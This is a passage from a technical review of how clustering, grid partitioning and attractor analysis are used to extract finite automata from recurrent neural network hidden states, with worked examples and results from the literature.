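Here n_k is the number of hidden states in the cluster, n_qk is the number of those that belong to automaton state q, and |Q| is the number of automaton states. The ambiguity is the entropy of the automaton states within the cluster. Because the logarithm has base |Q|, the ambiguity ranges from 0, when all members belong to one automaton state, to 1, when they are spread evenly over all of them. With four automaton states, a cluster with 90 members from one and 10 from another has an ambiguity of about 0.23. An even split between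 two of the four gives 0.5.

The score for a whole clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by size, and a clustering is perfect if the score is zero. In that case the conflicts in step 4 are harmless, because all members of a cluster belong to the same automaton state. On a given symbol they may enter different clusters, but these clusters all stand for the same next state. Splitting a cluster can never raise the weighted score, and a clustering with one hidden state per cluster is always perfect, so the score means little without the number of clusters.

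Muškardin and colleagues also fitted two linear classifiers, which did see the correct automaton states, to find out whether flat boundaries can separate them at all. With n for the number of automaton states and α for the bandwidth that the software estimates, the main results were:

| Method | Setting | Perfect results among 1,350 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | knows the automaton states | 1,235 (91%) |
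| Linear discriminant analysis | knows the automaton states | 1,003 (74%) |
| k-means | k = n | 49 (4%) |
| k-means | k = 6n | 629 (47%) |
| k-means | k = 8n | 783 (58%) |
| DBSCAN | radius 1.5 | 639 (47%) |
| OPTICS | default | 16 (1%) |
| Mean shift | bandwidth α/2 | 373 (28%) |
| Mean shift | bandwidth α/8 | 1,331 (99%) |

Mean shift performs best, but partly for the trivial reason that many of its clusters can hold only one or two hidden states. With the bandwidth α/8, it made up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states, a sample the researchers had reduced to save computing time. The k-means result is better evidence for the hypothesis. For an automaton with 12 states, 8n gives 96 clusters of about 100 hidden states each, so a perfect result reflects real grouping.

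One cluster per automaton state is almost never enough. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, shows why with a tanh network built by hand from an automaton. The network's hidden states form one dense cluster for each pair of automaton state and symbol, like the four groups in the parity example. When the researchers extracted automata from perfect clusterings of trained networks, minimization reduced these automata to the correct machines.

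The weighted ambiguity of k-means with k = 8n averaged only 0.018 over all networks, but it was 0.67 in the worst case. More accurate networks tended to have clearer clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity. GRUs gave the clearest clusters and ReLU networks the least clear, possibly because ReLU units have no upper limit at which states could gather. A researcher who does not already know the automaton cannot compute the ambiguity, and so cannot tell directly whether a network's clusters are reliable.

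### Context-free languages

Muškardin and colleagues repeated the test on 15 context-free languages, which are one level above regular languages in the Chomsky hierarchy. A simple example is the language of strings with some number of X's followed by the same number of Y's. No finite automaton can recognize this language, because the number of X's has no upper limit, but a pushdown automaton can, because it has a stack for storing symbols as well as a finite set of locations.

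All 600 networks in this test were more than 80% accurate, but k-means with k = 8n was perfect for only 10 of them when the clusters had to match the locations alone. When the clusters had to match the location together with either the stack's height or its top symbol, k-means was perfect for 16 networks (under 3%). The mean weighted ambiguity was about 0.24, compared with 0.018 for the regular languages. Logistic regression separated the locations perfectly in 43 networks (7%).

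A shortage of clusters does not explain the result for stack height, because the researchers tripled n for that test to allow 24 clusters per location. The strings had at most 15 symbols, so at most 16 heights are possible if each symbol adds no more than one item to the stack. Better training would not obviously help either, because the correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was −0.01. The hidden states of these networks mostly do not fall into groups that match the pushdown automaton, at least under the three descriptions of it that the researchers tried.

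Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering is unreliable for networks that process natural language, where they expect ambiguity to be even higher. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation. Natural language has no agreed automaton to compare the clusters with, so nobody can compute the ambiguity score.

### Chaos and nondeterminism

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) had raised two objections of principle long before these tests. One is that a cluster can serve as an automaton state only if the network states in it behave alike in the future, but in a chaotic network nearby states move apart.

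Kolen's example has three tanh units and no changing input. It outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01, which any clustering algorithm would put in a single cluster. After one step the ball had stretched, by the seventh step its points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole attractor. Although the network follows an exact rule, an extracted machine would look nondeterministic, because the same state would lead sometimes to output A and sometimes to output B with no difference in input.

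Smaller clusters only postpone the problem. If the distance between neighbouring states grows by a factor e^γ per step, a cluster of diameter d spreads to a size D after about ln(D/d)/γ steps. Halving d delays this by only (ln 2)/γ steps but multiplies the number of clusters needed to cover the attractor.

Kolen claims that the split must occur however small the cells of the partition are. This is true for small enough cells, but not for every partition. The map x → 3.6x(1−x), from a family that Kolen uses for illustration, is chaotic, yet it sends every point between 0.324 and 0.601 into the interval from 0.788 to 0.9, and every point of that interval back into the lower one. If the output depends only on which interval the point is in, a two-state machine that alternates between them predicts it indefinitely. Extraction fails when chaos carries states across a boundary that affects the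 output, as in Kolen's network. Kolen specified that network's weights directly, so it is not evidence of how often training leads to this.

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, found a way to test trained networks for the problem. Their networks had two hidden units and learned to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones. The analysis starts by dividing the hidden states into an accept region and a reject region, based on the network's output. It then splits each region according to where the symbols 0 and 1 send its points, and repeats this with the new regions. At every stage the regions are the states of an automaton, with an arrow from one region to another if a symbol sends any point in the first to the second.

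If every region eventually has only one arrow for each symbol, the machine is deterministic and no further splits occur. Blair and Pollack proved that it then matches the network exactly on strings of every length. The initial hidden state lies in the machine's initial region. Whenever the hidden state lies in the machine's current region, the only arrow for the next symbol must lead to the region that contains the next hidden state. The hidden state is therefore still in the machine's current region when the string ends. That region lies entirely on the accept side or the reject side, so the machine and the network give the same answer.

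A computer has to approximate this on a lattice of points, so Blair and Pollack compared lattices of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500. If the network behaves like a finite automaton, the size of the largest machine should level off as the lattice gets finer. Otherwise it should keep growing. They trained seven networks, one on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages. After the networks had learned their training strings, the machine for language 1 had two states at both resolutions, while the one for language 4 grew from 2,052 states to 7,248.

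With more training, the language 4 network changed abruptly between epochs 371 and 372. Its weights moved by only 0.004, but the machine found by the analysis went from 2,564 states to the correct four. The language 6 network also became regular, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 did not, even after 10,000 epochs. These three classified every training string correctly, yet apparently no finite automaton reproduces all their behavior. Kolen's warning therefore applies to some trained networks. Blair and Pollack used small training sets and suggest that fuller ones might keep networks away from such solutions.

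The network for language 5 shows that regular behavior does not require visible clusters. Its states looked like scattered points, but the analysis still produced a machine with seven states, three more than necessary. A distance-based algorithm would probably have failed on this network.

A nondeterministic machine is still useful. Its transitions include every move the network can make, so the network cannot do anything the machine rules out. From an early stage of the analysis of the language 2 network, Blair and Pollack could infer that the network rejects every string ending in 1. The approach becomes impractical for larger networks, since a lattice with 500 points per unit has 500^N points for N units.

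### The observer's choice of partition

Kolen's other objection is that the kind of machine one finds depends on how one divides up the states. He considers a point that moves round a circle at constant speed. An observer checks at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left and writes down r or l. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The strings from points rotating at many different speeds together form a context-free language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the motion stays the same, but the strings have three runs of nearly equal length and together form a context-sensitive language, which is one level higher in the Chomsky hierarchy.

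In this example, changing the partition changes the language class only for the whole collection of rotating points. A single point at a fixed speed produces at most three different strings per turn with two regions, and at most seven with three regions. Both sets of strings are finite and therefore regular, so the class stays the same for a single system.

A network trained to recognize strings also differs from a rotating point in having an output. Blair and Pollack use that output as their starting partition and derive every further boundary from it, so the observer chooses only the resolution. Kolen's objection is stronger against k-means or DBSCAN, where the researcher chooses the algorithm and its settings. The choice of algorithm can change the result greatly. When Muškardin and colleagues tested OPTICS and mean shift on the same networks, OPTICS was perfect for 16 and mean shift for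 1,331. The objection also matters for networks with continuous outputs, such as Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, because they provide no boundary between accept and reject.

### Training networks to form discrete states

Another response to Kolen is to change the training so that the network forms discrete states. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) moved the hidden state to the nearest corner of a cube at every step. Das and Mozer (1994) argue in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that this makes the training error flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so gradient descent cannot be used directly. Clustering after training has a different weakness, which is that nothing in the training encourages the states to form natural groups.

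Das and Mozer therefore put the clustering inside the network. Their system, DOLCE, treats each hidden state h as one of a finite set of true states c₁, c₂, …, blurred by Gaussian noise. From the distances it computes the probability p(i|h) that the true state is c_i, and it passes on the average

Σ_i c_i p(i|h)

in place of h. Early in training the Gaussians are wide and the average varies smoothly, so gradient descent works. As the error falls, the Gaussians narrow, until each hidden state moves practically all the way to one c_i. The training cost also includes the entropy of the overall probabilities of the true states, which pushes unnecessary ones out. The researcher only has to start with enough of them.

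On the Tomita languages, with 3,000 test strings and ten runs per language, DOLCE made fewer errors than an ordinary network, a network with clustering after training, and a network with rigid corners. This is evidence that discrete states help networks learn regular languages. It doesn't show whether ordinary networks have discrete states, because DOLCE assumes from the start that a finite set of states is enough.

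Noise can have a similar effect without any clustering module. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained tanh networks with the update

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + h(t−1) ∘ ξ + b),

where ξ is a fresh vector of Gaussian noise and ∘ multiplies component by component. A unit can protect itself from the noise by moving to the flat ends of tanh. For a summed input of 0 the slope is 1, and for an input of 3 it is about 0.01. The noise is proportional to the unit's previous activity, so it leaves silent units alone, and a penalty on the weights can switch off the units that the task does not need.

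In a network of 20 units trained on the third Tomita language, only four units stayed active, each close to −1 or 1. The hidden states formed eight compact clusters. For each input symbol, all states in a cluster moved to the same next cluster, and minimization reduced the eight clusters to the five states of the smallest correct automaton. The networks remained fully accurate on strings of a million symbols, although they were trained on strings of at most 100. An LSTM trained for comparison began to fail at around 300,000 symbols.

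Oliva and Lago-Fernández then pushed the hidden state out of its cluster at random, and it returned to the expected sequence of clusters within a few steps. This happens because the small slopes are the entries of D in the Jacobian J = DW, so small displacements shrink quickly. Nearby states therefore move closer together instead of separating, which removes the cause of Kolen's nondeterminism. The result applies only to networks trained with this noise.

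Changing the network is no drawback if the aim is to obtain an automaton. Kolen himself remarked that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who intends to discard it after the extraction. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) uses networks this way to obtain transducers, which are automata that also write output. A transducer can, for example, turn "run" with tags for the third person singular into "runs". Transducers run faster than neural networks and on weaker hardware, but an expert needs about 40 hours to write one for the inflection of a language.

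Ginn and colleagues first align the letters of each input with those of its output and train a simple recurrent network to produce the output symbol by symbol. They record the network's hidden states on the training words and on artificial words, because a transducer can process only strings for which it has transitions. They then cluster the states with k-means. DBSCAN and OPTICS brought no clear benefit. If a cluster has two frequent but conflicting transitions on the same symbol, they use a classifier to split it into new states. They drop rare conflicting transitions. Finally, they minimize the transducer.

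The training includes a penalty on the spectral norm of the recurrent weights, the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. Ginn and colleagues hoped that this would give the network fixed-point attractors, and they report that it made the extraction more robust. The penalty has to stay moderate because, with a norm below 1, every map of a tanh network would be a contraction, and the two parity states would converge during a long series of zeros.

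They chose simple networks over gated ones because an LSTM's memory cells hold information beyond the hidden state. That reason does not apply to a GRU, whose hidden state is its whole memory. Muškardin and colleagues got their clearest clusters from GRUs.

On inflection, the new transducers beat two classical learning algorithms in 21 of the 22 languages with reported scores. They did much worse at predicting pronunciation from spelling, with accuracies between 6% and 60%. One cause is that a letter's sound often depends on the letters after it, which the network has not yet read. When it reads the "c" in "cat" or "cent", for example, it cannot yet tell which sound the letter makes. For inflection in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted transducer matched the 86.5% accuracy of the expert's transducer but needed 280 states instead of 30.

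## When a cluster marks an attractor

The same two clusters can appear in a network that has an attractor in each of them and in a network that has none in either. Two networks with a single unit show this. Both read a symbol s at every step, which is +1 or −1 at random. Network A is linear,

h(t) = h(t−1)/3 + 2s(t)/3,

and network B uses tanh,

h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + 3s(t)).

In both networks the visited states form two clusters, and the last symbol determines which cluster the state is in. After +1, A's state lies between 1/3 and 1, and B's between 0.76 and 1. After −1, the signs are reversed. Clustering would give the same two groups, with the same transitions between them, for both networks.

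With the input at zero, A becomes the map h → h/3. Its only attractor is 0, in the gap between the clusters. B becomes h → tanh(2h), which has attractors at about 0.96 and −0.96, where the slope is 0.17. It also has an unstable fixed point at 0, where the slope is 2. After ten steps without input, A's state has shrunk by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, while B's is still close to 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the last symbol it received.

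B's attractors lie within the range of its clusters, but they do not produce the clusters. When s is +1 or −1, the slope of B's map is at most 0.84 for any h between −1 and 1. Two copies of B that start in different states but receive the same symbols therefore converge, just as two copies of A do, and their common state depends mainly on the latest symbols. The attractors at ±0.96 take effect only when the input stops, and it never stopped while the states were recorded.

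Whether a cluster marks an attractor also depends on which input we freeze. With s held at +1, A has an attractor at 1 and B has one just below 1, so the positive cluster marks an attractor of that map in both networks. To decide which inputs to freeze, we need to know under which inputs the task requires the network to keep its state.

### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network that reliably carries out the computation of a finite automaton must have a certain arrangement of hidden states and attractors. "Reliably" here means despite noise. Suppose that a disturbance ξ of length at most ε, where ε is some fixed positive number, shifts the initial state and every state after it:

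h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)) + ξ(t), with |ξ(t)| ≤ ε.

The network accepts a string if the final state lies in one region and rejects it if the final state lies in another. The regions do not overlap, and each is closed, meaning it includes its boundary. The network performs the computation robustly if it answers correctly for every string and every sequence of disturbances within the bound.

Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, state the theorem for a minimal finite automaton, in which no two states are equivalent. A network that robustly performs the automaton's computation must organize its state space into disjoint closed sets with nonempty interiors, one for each state of the automaton. Each set can consist of all the hidden states from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton does from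 the corresponding state.

To sketch a proof, let R(q) be the set of hidden states from which the network gives the same answers, regardless of disturbances, as the automaton gives from state q.

- The sets are disjoint. Any two states of a minimal automaton give different answers on some string, and a hidden state in both sets would have to give both answers.
- The sets are closed, because the update map is continuous and the accept and reject regions are closed.
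- Each set contains a ball of radius ε. If an undisturbed run reaches the hidden state h when the automaton is in state q, a disturbance at that step could have moved the network to any point within ε of h. It must answer correctly from all of these points.

The ball of radius ε also explains why grid extraction can work. If a box has a diagonal shorter than ε and contains an undisturbed visited state, the whole box lies within one set. Blair and Pollack cite Casey for the consequence that, if the network robustly models an automaton, the grid method of Giles and colleagues will find it at a fine enough resolution. The theorem does not imply that the visited states in one set form a single dense group. Each parity state in the earlier example had two groups, and Blair and Pollack's network for language 5 had no obvious groups.

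Networks A and B show what the noise assumption adds. If the input can also be 0 and the task is to report the last nonzero symbol, the automaton has two states, and the symbol 0 leaves both unchanged. Without noise, A solves this task for strings of any length, because dividing h by 3 never changes its sign. Its two sets are then the positive and the negative numbers, which are not closed, and neither contains the attractor at 0. With disturbances of up to 0.001, A can fail after six zeros, because a state that started at 1 has fallen to 0.0014, while the disturbances may have added up to 0.0015 in the opposite direction.

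B tolerates disturbances of up to 0.2 at every step. Suppose its state lies between 0.33 and 1.2. On the symbol 0, tanh(2h) is at least 0.57, so the state remains above 0.33 after the disturbance. On +1, even a state of −1.2 moves to tanh(0.6) = 0.54, which is also still above 0.33 after the disturbance. The same holds with the signs reversed, so B can read zeros indefinitely without losing the stored symbol.

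It also matters that the noise is bounded. According to Maass and Sontag's *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, recurrent networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognize many regular languages. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it will occasionally push a state out of any region. If it moved a parity network into the wrong region with a probability of 1% per step, the network's accuracy would fall to about 57% after 100 steps, and eventually to chance.

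Casey also drew the corollary that networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations. Casey (1998) acknowledged in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* that the proof was technically incorrect because it relied on a more general version of the theorem than the published one. The correction states the more general theorem and gives a new proof of the corollary.

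Whether the theorem applies to a trained network is an empirical question. Carrasco and colleagues describe a common failure. On strings about as long as the training strings, the hidden states form clusters that look like automaton states. On longer strings, the clusters blur and finally merge, and the outputs become wrong. Clusters recorded from short strings are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

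### Loops require attractors

Suppose the symbol a keeps the automaton in state q. Then F_a must map R(q) into itself, and because of the noise, every point within ε of F_a(h) must also lie in R(q) for each h in R(q). Applying F_a repeatedly to R(q) gives a sequence of sets, each contained in the one before. Since the hidden states of a tanh network are bounded, these sets have a nonempty intersection. All states in R(q) converge to this intersection, so it is an attractor when the input is held at a.

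The same argument applies to a string of symbols. If reading a and then b returns the automaton to q, the composed map F_b(F_a(h)) sends R(q) into itself with the same margin and so has an attractor there. The attractor may be more complicated than a fixed point, or even chaotic, as long as it stays within R(q).

Tino, Horne and Giles (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the same relation between loops and attractors without noise, assuming that the network reproduces the automaton exactly. If state q has a loop on the symbol a, F_a still maps the set for q into itself, but this is no longer enough to guarantee an attractor. For example, the identity map h → h maps every set into itself but attracts nothing. Network A on a series of zeros is another example.

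They therefore added a condition on the weights. If the states in the set accumulate near a corner of the state space and the weights are large enough, there is an attracting fixed point near that corner. The map h → tanh(μh) shows the effect of the weight μ in the simplest case. For μ up to 1, the only fixed point is 0. Above 1, there are two attractors, one on each side of 0, at about ±0.50 for μ = 1.1 and ±0.96 for μ = 2.

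Tino and colleagues also trained a network with two state units on a machine with three states. They covered the square of possible hidden states with a grid of several hundred points per side and grouped the points from which the network gave the same outputs on a set of test strings. This gave three connected regions, one for each state of the machine. They then fed the network the same symbol over and over:

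| State of the machine | On a | On b | Attractor in its region under frozen a | Attractor in its region under frozen b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays in 1 | goes to 2 | fixed point | one point of a two-step cycle |
| 2 | goes to 3 | goes to 1 | none | the other point of the cycle |
| 3 | stays in 3 | stays in 3 | fixed point | fixed point |

Every loop in the machine had an attracting fixed point, and Tino and colleagues saw no other stable representation of a loop in their simulations. State 2 appears as a region but has no attractor under a, because a sends all its hidden states to the region of state 3. In a second experiment, they trained a network with three state units on a machine in which repeating a leads through five states in turn. With the input held at a, the network had an attracting cycle of five points.

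State 2 still lies on a cycle, so the map for two b's in a row has an attractor in its region. Other states lie on no cycle. Consider a machine that ignores zeros until it reads the first 1, then accepts or rejects the string based only on the next symbol. It has one state for having just read the first 1. Many strings lead to that state, such as 1, 01 and 001, so the hidden states may well form a tight cluster. But any further symbol takes the machine out of the state, and no string brings it back. Each string therefore sends that state's whole region into a different one, so none of the maps for the task's symbols, alone or composed, can have an attractor there.

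A researcher can therefore use an extracted automaton to decide where to look for attractors. For each state of the automaton, the researcher finds the shortest string that leads back to that state, which has at most n symbols if the automaton has n states. The researcher then searches for fixed points of the composed map, starting from the network states in the corresponding cluster. Freezing the input at zero is appropriate only if the network has to keep its state when the input is zero. Often it doesn't have to, because many networks represent each symbol by setting one input unit to 1, so a vector of zeros doesn't represent any symbol.

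### Parity worked through

A single unit can compute parity if each symbol has its own recurrent weight, as in Blair and Pollack's networks. Let the two maps be

F₀(h) = tanh(2h) and F₁(h) = tanh(−2h),

and let positive states stand for "even" and negative ones for "odd". The symbol 0 loops on both states of the parity machine. The map F₀ accordingly has an attractor in each region, at about 0.96 and −0.96, like network B without input.

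The symbol 1 loops on neither state. The only fixed point of F₁ is 0, which lies on the border between the regions and is unstable because its slope is −2. Under a series of ones, the state instead alternates between 0.96 and −0.96. To find these two states as fixed points, one has to compose the map with itself:

F₁(F₁(h)) = tanh(2 tanh(2h)).

The map for two ones has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The slope of a composed map is the product of the slopes at each step, so it is 4 at 0 and (−0.17)², or about 0.03, at the other two. The points at ±0.96 are therefore attractors.

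Any string with an even number of ones returns the machine to the state it started from, so the composed map for that string has an attractor in each region. A string with an odd number of ones sends each region to the other.

### How training can merge hidden states

The theorem describes what a robust network must look like, but not why training should produce one. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe study this question for streaming parity, the parity machine's task. They trained a ReLU network with 100 recurrent units on all 2,046 strings of up to 10 symbols. Its error also fell to zero on test strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

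Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton at every epoch of training, treating hidden states within a small distance of each other as the same state. Because the initial weights were small, the first automata had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. As the network learned, the automaton grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. States began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the error dropped suddenly for all string lengths at once.

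The explanation starts from two strings that require the same outputs for every continuation. If the network's outputs after them differ, training can reduce the difference by moving the two hidden states together or by making the outputs less sensitive to the distance between them. Van Rossem and Saxe modelled both changes for a nearby pair under gradient descent. The squared distance between the two states ends at zero if K is negative and at K otherwise, where

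K = d² − N (τ_y/τ_h) g.

Here d is the initial distance and g is the average squared difference in output divided by d², which measures how sensitive the outputs are at the start. N is the number of continuations in the training data, and τ_h and τ_y are the time scales on which training changes the hidden states and the outputs. A larger N promotes merging because every continuation helps move the same two hidden states, while each output relation is trained by only one continuation. If the required outputs differ for some continuation, the distance stays above zero.

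The model predicts that merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights, and that it affects longer strings first. The experiments matched these predictions. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same outputs for every continuation, and merging occurred only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, they found a sharp boundary between networks that classified strings of length 100 perfectly and networks that fitted the training strings with a tree and were right only half the time on longer strings. A network can therefore reach zero training error with either kind of internal organization.

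Many equivalent pairs never merged, so the final automaton had far more than two states. Minimization reduced it to the two-state parity machine, which shows that it is correct on strings of every length. Agreement on all strings of up to 10 symbols would not have proved this, since an automaton that large could make its first mistake at length 11.

Van Rossem and Saxe did not search for fixed points or add noise, so the evidence for attractors is indirect. Some of it comes from tests on strings of 10,000 symbols. If small differences grew by even 1% per step, rounding errors would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³ over such a string and spoil the answer. The test makes instability unlikely, but it cannot show that states return after a disturbance, because rounding errors would also stay small if differences neither grew nor shrank. The model also leaves out noise, regularization and interactions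 among more than two states, although experiments with tanh units and with randomly generated automata gave similar results.

### Removing the input and perturbing the state

In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2022) credit attractor models with describing how the brain maintains persistent activity and corrects errors. A researcher can test for persistence by taking states from every cluster, removing the input and letting the network run. To test for error correction, the researcher can displace the state and observe whether it returns.

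Removing the input distinguishes networks A and B. All states of A go to 0, while those of B stay in the half they started in. Removing the input must mean switching to one under which the task requires the state to persist. This is zero for the 3-bit flip-flop, and the symbol 0 or a pair of ones for parity. The run must also last longer than the task, or a slowly changing state will look like an attractor.

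Displacing the state is less informative if the input continues, because new symbols can replace the old state. If we shift the state of A by 0.3 while it keeps reading symbols, the difference from the undisturbed run shrinks threefold at each step and is down to 0.001 after five steps. A appears to correct the error, even though it has no attractor in either cluster when the input is zero. This can happen whenever some input string leads the automaton to the same state from every starting state. Parity has no such string. If a parity network returns to the correct sequence of clusters after a displacement, the network must have kept the parity, because the inputs cannot have restored it.

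With the input removed, the test also measures the size of the basin. If we push B from 0.96 down to 0.46, it moves to 0.72, 0.90 and 0.95 in the next three steps. If we push it to −0.24, it crosses the unstable point at 0 and ends near −0.96.

In larger networks, the direction of the push matters. In a network of 100 units, a random push typically has only about a tenth of its length along any given direction, such as the line from one cluster to the next. Small random pushes can therefore make every state look very stable, even if a push of the same size towards a neighbouring cluster would make the network switch. Both kinds of push are worth testing.

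Inagaki and colleagues (2019) used a version of these tests in the frontal cortex of mice that had to remember during a delay which movement to make. Neural activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, could have remained high during the delay for several reasons. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) illustrates two of them with a ball on a landscape. With a continuous attractor, the ball lies on flat ground and stays wherever it is. With two discrete attractors, it rolls into one of two valleys.

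The delay was a test of persistence because the instruction had ended. During the delay, the activity moved towards one of two end points, each corresponding to a direction of movement. When the researchers briefly shifted the activity with light, it usually returned to the same end point, which fits two valleys better than flat ground. Occasionally, it went to the other end point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. These errors connect the end points to the animal's behavior. In contrast, the idle attractors of network B had no effect on its states while it was reading symbols.

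The activity could also have persisted because individual cells responded slowly or fired in longer bursts. To test this, the researchers recorded from inside single neurons and injected current into them. According to the Simons Foundation, they found no slowing of the cells' internal dynamics and no change in the number of bursts during the delay, which makes it more likely that the connections between cells maintain the activity. The rest of the brain remained connected, so the experiment could not remove all input. A return to the end point is therefore evidence of an attractor in the circuit as a whole, which may extend beyond the area the researchers disturbed.

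## When clusters reflect the input sequence

The clusters of network A reflect its latest input symbols, because each update shrinks the differences in hidden state that earlier symbols caused. Any recurrent network whose maps shrink distances, trained or not, will arrange its hidden states by recent input, so a clustering algorithm may find structure that was there before training.

### Clusters in random networks

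Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had published a cluster diagram of their untrained network, in which the hidden states were already grouped by the most recent symbol. Cleeremans and colleagues nevertheless attributed the clusters they found after training to the training itself. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) disputed this using untrained networks.

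He used the same grammar as they did, the Reber grammar, which generates strings of the symbols t, p, s, x and v between a start marker and an end marker. His network had only two hidden units, so that he could plot its states, and one map for each of the five symbols:

h(t) = σ(W h(t−1) + b_s).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps each component to a value between 0 and 1. The weights W are the same for all symbols, while the offset b_s depends on the symbol s. Kolen drew the weights and offsets from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He then ran the network on every Reber string of up to eight symbols and clustered the hidden states.

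The hidden states grouped by the last two symbols. In a valid Reber string, the last two symbols also determine the state of the grammar. One symbol is not enough, because after an s the grammar is in state 1 if the symbol before was t or s, but in state 5 if it was x. The clusters of a random network thus matched the states of an automaton that the network had never learned. Kolen repeated the analysis with a network that has a separate random weight matrix for each symbol, and its states showed the same kind of hierarchy.

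His explanation comes from the theory of iterated function systems, which are sets of maps applied one after another in varying order. One of his examples has three maps. Each shrinks the unit square to half its width and height and places the copy in a different corner: map 1 in the upper left, map 2 in the lower left and map 3 in the lower right. Wherever a point started, the quarter it is in shows which map acted last, its position within that quarter shows which map acted before that, and so on. For example, a point in the lower right part of the upper left quarter got there by map 3 and then map 1.

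Kolen describes the maps of common recurrent networks as volume-reducing. For the weights he printed, the determinant of W is about 0.11 and the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so each map shrinks areas to less than 0.7% of their original size. Area reduction alone would not explain the clusters, because a map can reduce area while stretching distances in one direction, as some chaotic maps do. Kolen's maps also shrink every distance. The spectral norm of W is about 1.09, so applying a map multiplies the distance between two states by at most 0.27. Two strings with the same last two symbols therefore lead to states at most 0.11 apart, in a square with sides of length 1.

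Kolen concluded that the best-known "discovery" of trained recurrent networks does not depend on training, and that training seems mainly to adjust how the network turns its states into outputs. His demonstration supports the first claim better than the second, since he trained nothing. The Reber grammar also suits his argument because the last two symbols determine its state, whereas no fixed number of recent symbols determines parity. Even on this grammar, the random network's states after random sequences of symbols covered much the same regions as its states after valid strings. Kolen notes that an output layer with flat boundaries would therefore struggle to tell valid strings from invalid ones.

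### A bound for shared suffixes

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this explanation into a bound. Suppose every map is a contraction with the same factor C below 1:

|F_a(h) − F_a(h′)| ≤ C |h − h′|

for every symbol a and any two states h and h′. Take two histories that end in the same r symbols, and let h and h′ be the states just before this shared suffix. From there on, the same maps act on both states in the same order. The first symbol reduces their distance to at most C|h − h′|, the second to at most C²|h − h′|, and after all r symbols

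distance ≤ C^r |h − h′| ≤ C^r D,

where D is the diameter of the state space, the largest distance between any two states. For N logistic units D is √N, and for N tanh units it is 2√N.

Because the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, C is at most a quarter of the spectral norm of the recurrent weights. Tiňo and colleagues drew the initial weights of their 16-unit networks from the range −0.5 to 0.5. A random matrix of this kind typically has a spectral norm of about 2.3, so C is about 0.58. Two histories that share their last ten symbols then lead to states within about 0.02 of each other, in a space of diameter 4.

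Network A shows the arrangement exactly. Its update is h′ = h/3 + 2s/3, so C is 1/3, and its states lie between −1 and 1, so D is 2. After a +, the state lies between 1/3 and 1. Another + takes this range to [7/9, 1]. The four possible endings give:

| Last two symbols, in order | Range of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| −, − | [−1, −7/9] |
| +, − | [−5/9, −1/3] |
| −, + | [1/3, 5/9] |
| +, + | [7/9, 1] |

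Each range has length 2/9, which equals the bound C²D. Taking one more symbol into account splits each range into two pieces a third as long, with a gap between them. Depending on its settings, a clustering algorithm can therefore find two, four or eight clusters in this network, and none of these numbers is the correct one.

The bound ensures that histories with a shared suffix end in nearby states, but it does not guarantee visible clusters, because histories with different suffixes may also end close together. For example, the update h′ = 0.6h + 0.4s is also a contraction, but the state lies between −0.2 and 1 after a + and between −1 and 0.2 after a −, so the ranges overlap. Separate groups appear when the input moves the state far enough compared with the remaining effect of earlier inputs.

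The bound also limits what a contracting network can compute. If a machine keeps only the last L symbols and runs them through the network from a fixed starting state, it ends within C^L·D of the network's actual state. To any fixed precision, the network therefore behaves like a machine with a finite memory for recent symbols, so it cannot solve parity for long strings.

### Predictions from untrained clusters

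Christiansen and Chater had called the structure in untrained networks their architectural bias. Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful it is for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. They built what they call a neural prediction machine:

1. Run the network on a training sequence and record its hidden states.
2. Group the hidden states with k-means, using up to 300 clusters.
3. For each cluster i, count how often each symbol a comes next. Call this count N(i, a).
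4. Estimate the probability of a in cluster i as (N(i, a) + 1/A) / (N(i) + 1), where A is the number of symbols in the alphabet and N(i) is the sum of the counts for the cluster.

On a new sequence, the network updates its hidden state as usual, and the method predicts from the table for the cluster that contains the state. The clusters replace only the output layer. The method needs no transitions between clusters, so it avoids the conflicts that arise in extracting an automaton, but it also does not produce an automaton that a person could read. For an untrained network, the recurrent weights stay random and only the table depends on the training sequence.

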